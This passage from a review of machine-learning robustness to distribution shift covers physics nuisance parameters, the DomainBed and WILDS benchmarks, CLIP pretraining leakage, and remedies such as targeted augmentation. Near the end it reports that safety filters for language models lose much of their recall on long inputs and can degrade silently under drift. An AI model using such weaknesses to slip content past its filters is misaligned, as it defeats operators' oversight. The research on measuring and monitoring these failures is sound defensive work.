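|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal training | Data at the nominal z | Matched or beat most remedies on Higgs data near the nominal scale | Loses precision when z is far from nominal |
| Augmentation | Simulated shifts and a distribution for z | Best on rotated digits; no gain on Higgs data for Estrade and colleagues; narrower intervals in the later Higgs study, partly from finer interpolation | One compromise score for all z |
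| Adversarial decorrelation | Simulated shifts labelled with z | No clear gain over nominal training on Higgs data | The adversary learns little if single events barely reveal z |
| Tangent propagation | The effect of a small shift on each example | Good on rotated digits; no gain on Higgs data | Stabilises many events that the measurement rejects |
| Conditioned classifier | Simulated shifts labelled with z, and a fit or estimate of z | Near-ideal precision at every z that Ghosh and colleagues reported | Tested with one nuisance parameter, without a check of coverage |
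| Learned shift model with unbinned fit (HEPHY) | Simulations at several values of each parameter that changes features | Width 0.460, coverage 66.8% | Errors in the learned model can bias μ |
| Contrastive flow with histogram fit (IBRAHIME) | Simulated shifts and many pseudo-experiments | Width 0.497, coverage 67.0% | Coverage depends on simulating the right shifts |
| Decision trees with quantile regression (HZUME) | Simulated data sets with known μ | Width 0.813, coverage 66.6% | Much wider intervals |
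| Ensembles of small networks (lensing) | Maps simulated with varying nuisance parameters | Near-correct coverage on new draws of the known shifts | Can overfit a small set of training cosmologies |

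## Tests on shifts that occurred in the world

In most applications outside physics, researchers do not control the size of a shift and often cannot identify a single parameter that describes it. When a classifier is applied to data from a new hospital, camera, region or year, many things change at once. Researchers study such shifts by collecting data from several domains and excluding some domains from training.

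### Building a fair test

Researchers usually train a classifier on all but one domain, measure its accuracy on the domain left out, and repeat this with each domain left out in turn. In this task, called domain generalisation, training uses no examples from the new domain, whereas domain-adversarial networks are normally trained with unlabelled examples from it.

The baseline is ordinary training, which pools the training domains and minimises the average loss. For a fair comparison, a specialised algorithm and the baseline must have the same network, pretrained weights and number of attempts at tuning settings such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty.

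Tuning is awkward because the tester has no data from the hidden domain to tune on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, distinguish three rules for choosing the settings:

- Pooled validation holds back some examples from every training domain and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on all of them together.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains without one of the training domains, measures accuracy on it, repeats this for each training domain and picks the settings with the best average.
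- Test-domain validation picks the settings on labelled examples from the hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report it for comparison but do not consider it a valid way to run a benchmark.

The effect of a shift on accuracy is also easy to mismeasure. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, discuss a program that finds heads of wheat in photographs, trained on images from Europe and tested on images from North America. A lower score on the North American images could mean that the program transfers badly, or just that the wheat there grows more densely and is harder to pick out. To separate the two, they kept the test photographs fixed and changed only the training data. The program scored 49.6% without North American training images and 63.3% with some, so the shift itself lowered the score by about 14 points.

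### DomainBed

By 2020 there were dozens of algorithms for domain generalisation, but their inventors had tested them on different data, with different networks and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz re-ran eight of them, along with ordinary training, in a common program called DomainBed, using seven image collections. Two contain handwritten digits with artificial changes of angle or colour, and the other five contain photographs, sketches, cartoons, product images and wildlife-camera pictures. They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and hidden domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

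The table gives the accuracy on hidden domains, averaged over the seven collections, for ordinary training and six of the eight algorithms.

| Algorithm | Pooled validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL (matches means and covariances of features) | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Mixup (blends examples from two domains) | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
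| MMD (matches whole feature distributions) | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| Domain-adversarial network | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group-robust training | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

No algorithm beat ordinary training by as much as one point under any of the rules.

The coloured digits show why the choice of validation rule matters. The link between colour and label changes from domain to domain in this dataset, which is the problem invariant risk minimisation addresses. The method reached 70.2% accuracy with test-domain validation, against 58.5% for ordinary training. With pooled validation, the two methods scored about the same, at 51.8% and 52.0%. The algorithm could find a better classifier, but a user would need labels from the new domain to recognise it. Pooled validation probably favours settings that exploit colour, because colour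 helps in the training domains.

The same digits account for most of the apparent weakness of leave-one-domain-out validation. On them, the accuracy of ordinary training fell from 52.0% with pooled validation to 34.2% with leave-one-domain-out. Its average accuracy over the other six collections fell only from 69.5% to 68.7%.

Ordinary training in DomainBed also beat the best published results on the four collections that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared. On pictures of household objects, for example, it reached 67.5% accuracy against 65.5%. They attribute this partly to a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning, and note that the competing methods might improve with the same changes. The study is therefore evidence that earlier baselines were weak, but it does not prove that the specialised algorithms cannot work.

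### WILDS

The DomainBed collections are somewhat artificial, since few people need a classifier trained on photographs to recognise cartoons. Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in several fields to assemble ten data sets with more realistic shifts. On each, they compared ordinary training with CORAL, invariant risk minimisation and group-robust training. Where the data allowed, they chose the settings using domains separate from both the training and test domains.

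The table shows six of the ten. The scores are accuracies, except the one for animals, which is an average over species that gives rare ones equal weight.

| Task | What changes | Familiar data | Shifted data | Best specialised algorithm on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Animals in wildlife photographs | Camera | 47.0% | 31.0% | 32.8% |
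| Land use in satellite images | Year, in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% | 31.7% |
| Toxic online comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| Ratings in product reviews | Reviewer (10th percentile) | 71.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% |
| Code completion | Software project | 75.4% | 67.9% | 65.9% |

The only large gain was on the toxic comments task. All of its groups appear in the training data, but one is rare, so giving that group more weight helps. CORAL and invariant risk minimisation also improved on this task, to 65.6% and 66.3%, but Koh and colleagues attribute those gains to their code's oversampling of the rare group. There was no comparable gain on tasks where the test domains were new.

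WILDS provides little evidence about how often natural shifts reduce accuracy, because Koh and colleagues chose data sets for their large drops and left out others where accuracy did not fall much. The omitted data sets included object recognition from cars in different places and Yelp reviews by different users.

### Does the finding still hold?

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated this test on classifiers that combine several kinds of signal, such as video and sound. They compared ordinary training with eight specialised algorithms, tuned them all equally, and trained 7,402 networks. The last column gives the accuracy of a network trained directly on the test domain.

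| Task | Ordinary training | Best specialised algorithm | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoons (video and sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults (vibration and sound) | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment (video, sound and text) | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which is fair for sentiment but not for motor faults, where the best algorithm gained eight points. The third column overstates the benefit of the specialised algorithms, because it shows the best one for each task, chosen after the test. A user would have to choose beforehand, and the ranking changes between tasks. The best algorithm for kitchens came last on motor faults, slightly below ordinary training.

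So far, better tuning rules have not made the specialised methods work well either. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tested a rule that uses the differences between training domains. It keeps the 16 best of 64 settings by pooled validation, then picks the one with the highest leave-one-domain-out accuracy after subtracting the spread across domains. Zaveri designed the rule on two image collections, froze it, and tried it on two others with 14 hidden domains. On average it scored 0.1 points higher than pooled validation, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0, but it did worse on nine of the 14 domains. The study is small, and the interval is consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm.

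### How much comes from pretraining

Most image classifiers now start from a model pretrained on a huge collection of web images. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of domain generalisation does not cover pretrained weights.

CLIP, a common starting point, is a model that learns to give an image and its caption similar internal representations. It can classify an image without further training by comparing it with the names of the classes. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) re-ran tests on five of the DomainBed collections with a version of CLIP trained on 400 million captioned images. They split the test images by how well CLIP had matched each one to its correct label before further training.

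| Method | All images | Well matched beforehand | Poorly matched beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary training | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| CLIPood (stays close to CLIP's weights and outputs) | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Trained on the test domain as well | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Ordinary training lowered CLIP's average accuracy to 65.5%, with declines on every collection except the wildlife cameras. That is barely above the 63.8% that ordinary training averaged on the same five collections in DomainBed with a much older network, although the two studies tuned differently. Pretraining on the web evidently helps a lot, but careless retraining on a few domains can remove most of the benefit.

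About six of the 12.6 points by which CLIPood beats ordinary training come from preserving what CLIP learned in pretraining, and the rest are an improvement on untouched CLIP. CORAL, which aims for invariance, still gained nothing. A possible reason, suggested in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), is that forcing a pretrained model to ignore the domain makes it lose useful features.

I don't think the table's exact rankings overturn DomainBed, because Teterwak and colleagues used each method's recommended settings and did not tune the methods equally.

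The poorly matched images are also harder, since even a network trained on the test domain classified only 75.8% of them correctly. But every method trailed that network by more on these images than on the well-matched ones. CLIPood trailed it by about 19 points on the poorly matched images and about 6 on the well-matched ones.

### Test domains in the pretraining data

CLIP was trained on 400 million images from the web, including many sketches and cartoons, so sketches may not be new to it even when a test treats them as an unseen domain. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* reports that data leakage often compromises tests of such models.

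Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous. They used most of these images to train a classifier, which sorted the rest of a large web collection. At least 7.9% of the collection, about 16 million images, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet, the older standard training set. They then trained CLIP from scratch on three sets of 57 million images each.

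| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Training without renditions cut accuracy on renditions by almost half but barely changed accuracy on photographs. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 to 57 million images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to persist at larger scales. Removing near-copies of the test images is not enough to prevent leakage, because an earlier data set cleaned that way still held about 11 million renditions.

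Sketches that leaked into the training data are useful if the goal is to classify sketches. They become a problem when a user takes a high score on sketches as evidence that the model will perform well in a domain that is rare on the web, such as images from one laboratory's microscope.

Training on more varied domains helps models handle unseen ones. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports this from experiments that controlled which domains CLIP saw, and also finds that the benefit depends on how closely the added domains relate to the test domain. Surprisingly, models that had seen some classes in the test domain often did slightly worse than models that had never seen that domain.

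### Accuracy on familiar and on shifted data

If specialised algorithms rarely help, a user might simply choose the classifier that does best on familiar data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that this often works. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data. After a change of scale, the points lay close to a straight line:

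Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching point on a standard Gaussian, and a and b depend on the shift. For a remake of the CIFAR-10 test set, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. For satellite images from later years it accounted for 98.4%. Longer training, more data from the same source or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

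The two-feature example can produce such a line. Suppose both sensors become noisier, raising the standard deviation within each class from 1 to 1.5. This divides Φ⁻¹(accuracy) by 1.5 for every straight-line rule through the origin, so the rules keep the same order. Accuracy drops from 92.1% to 82.7% for the rule that uses both features, and from 84.1% to 74.8% for a rule that uses only one.

A drift of 1 in x₁ breaks the pattern. A rule that uses only x₁ and a rule that uses only x₂ are both 84.1% accurate on familiar data, so that accuracy cannot be used to tell which feature a model relies on. After the drift, the x₁ rule is 73.9% accurate and the x₂ rule is still 84.1% accurate.

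The tumour slides in WILDS seem to show a similar pattern. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation, but strong augmentation reduced it.

Other exceptions have turned up since:

- Models trained on images alone and models trained on images with text follow two separate lines, according to *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024). A model of the latter kind can therefore be worse on familiar images and better on shifted ones. How serious a model's mistakes are (confusing two breeds of dog, say, or a dog and a truck) predicted shifted accuracy better across both kinds.
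- Wrong labels can reverse the slope. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), this happened on coloured digits when networks memorised mislabelled examples and the data also contained misleading features. With clean labels, or when training stopped early, the usual relation returned.
- Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found reversed relations in several real data sets. They warn that studies which choose models by familiar accuracy will necessarily miss the best ones in these cases.

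That warning applies to DomainBed and its successors too, since pooled validation is a choice by familiar accuracy.

### The tumour classifier and targeted augmentation

The tumour slides are the clearest medical case, although they are a benchmark built from real hospital data, not a record of a system in clinical use. The classifier has to decide whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. It was trained on slides from three hospitals and was 93.2% accurate on new slides from those hospitals, but 70.3% accurate on slides from another hospital. CORAL, invariant risk minimisation and group-robust training all gave lower average accuracy than this at the new hospital, though results varied by 6 to 8 points between training runs.

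Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and in the training data stain colour happened to correlate with the presence of tumour. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) therefore randomly varied the colours during training, along the axes of the two dyes that laboratories use. Accuracy at a new hospital rose to 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best earlier approach.

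The augmentation is targeted because it preserves other differences between hospitals. One training hospital had more patients with later-stage cancer, and the stage affects how the tissue looks in ways that help classification at any hospital. A method that removes every difference between hospitals would remove these clues as well. Targeted augmentation also helped on two other tasks, but less. For wildlife cameras, Gao and colleagues pasted animals onto backgrounds from other cameras that had photographed the same species, which changes the trees but roughly preserves the habitat. The score rose from 33.3% to 36.5%. For recordings of birdsong, a similar method raised the score from 31.8% to 37.8%.

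### Reweighting and retraining the last layer

Targeted augmentation requires knowing what varies. An easier repair is possible if the training data contain a misleading clue and a few labelled examples that contradict it.

Suppose one feature c of an image has mean y and variance 1 in each class, and the background b agrees with the label y in 95% of training examples. The ideal classifier for these data predicts class +1 when 2c + 2.94b is positive. It is 96% accurate overall, but only 32% accurate on images whose background disagrees with the label. The ideal classifier for a data set with equal numbers of agreeing and disagreeing images gives the background no weight. It is 84% accurate in both groups, so it does much better on the rare group but worse on average over the original data.

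In a neural network, the last layer does this weighting. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes refitting only that layer on balanced data. The method works markedly better with held-out examples than with reused training data, which fits the earlier point about networks that memorise their training data.

Last-layer retraining assumes that the network has already learned the useful feature through ordinary training but relies too much on the misleading one, as *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) explains. It cannot supply a feature that the network never learned. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains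 susceptible to misleading features.

### Labelled examples from the new domain

Labels from the new domain help more reliably than any of the algorithms in WILDS. Adding some test-domain data to the training set raised accuracy in the worst region of the satellite images from 32.3% to 48.6%. It also raised accuracy from 29.9% to 39.8% in a task where the classifier identifies genetic changes from pictures of cells. These experiments used many labelled examples, so they do not show how much a few dozen would help.

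The two-feature example suggests that a few labelled examples can be enough if the shift is simple. With ten, a user can subtract the known class mean from each reading to estimate each sensor's drift separately. At a drift of 1 in x₁, correcting both sensors this way lowers the average error from 12.8% to about 8.9%. Unlike the estimates from unlabelled data, this method needs no assumption about how common the classes are or which sensor has drifted. A new hospital may differ in far more than two numbers, in which case ten labels would not be enough.

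### Text filters and long inputs

Companies that run language models often use a separate classifier to screen user inputs and model outputs. Developers train and test these classifiers almost entirely on short texts, but conversations and documents can be very long.

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 widely used filters on inputs of increasing length, the longest 128 times as long as the shortest. Recall, the share of unsafe texts that a filter catches, fell steadily with length, by more than 50% on average. Length also affects classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of its text, according to work cited in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026).

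An operator may not notice that a classifier has lost accuracy. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) cites a case in which a small drift in a filter's inputs destroyed its accuracy while its confidence stayed high. Rosenfeld and Garg found something similar for images.

### Why the physics results look different

No result in DomainBed or WILDS matches the near-ideal precision of the conditioned classifier in the Higgs tests. The main reason is that physicists can simulate data at any value of the energy scale and fit that value, but the difference between one hospital and the next has no comparable parameter to adjust.

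A benchmark with three training hospitals provides only three examples of what a hospital can be like, however many slides each one supplies. Suppose one of the three has far more tumours than the others, and each hospital independently has a 50% chance of having each of 20 incidental traits, such as a brand of scanner or a tint in the stain. On average, five of those traits will distinguish the hospital with more tumours from both of the others, and a classifier can mistake any of them for a sign of disease. With ten hospitals, the average falls to 0.04. In a related result, Gao and colleagues prove that linear models generalise poorly when there are fewer training domains than features that vary between domains.

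Physicists and pathologists also have different goals. A physicist can accept a wider interval if the shift is uncertain, but a pathologist needs the right label for each slide, and even a perfect estimate of the uncertainty would not correct a wrong one.

But robustness methods can work well outside physics and help little within it. Stain colour is much like an energy scale, because people know which dyes are involved and can vary them on a computer. Augmentation recovered most of the accuracy lost to stain differences. In physics, decorrelation helped Ghosh and Nachman's jet classifier as little on an unseen simulator as invariance methods do in WILDS.

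*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* describes a monitor for shifts that nobody can model. It raises an alarm when the distribution of a filter's recent scores moves too far from that of its earlier scores. The method then reweights its calibration data and withholds a verdict on doubtful inputs. These steps are meant to restore the guaranteed coverage, but they often failed to do so in the paper's tests.
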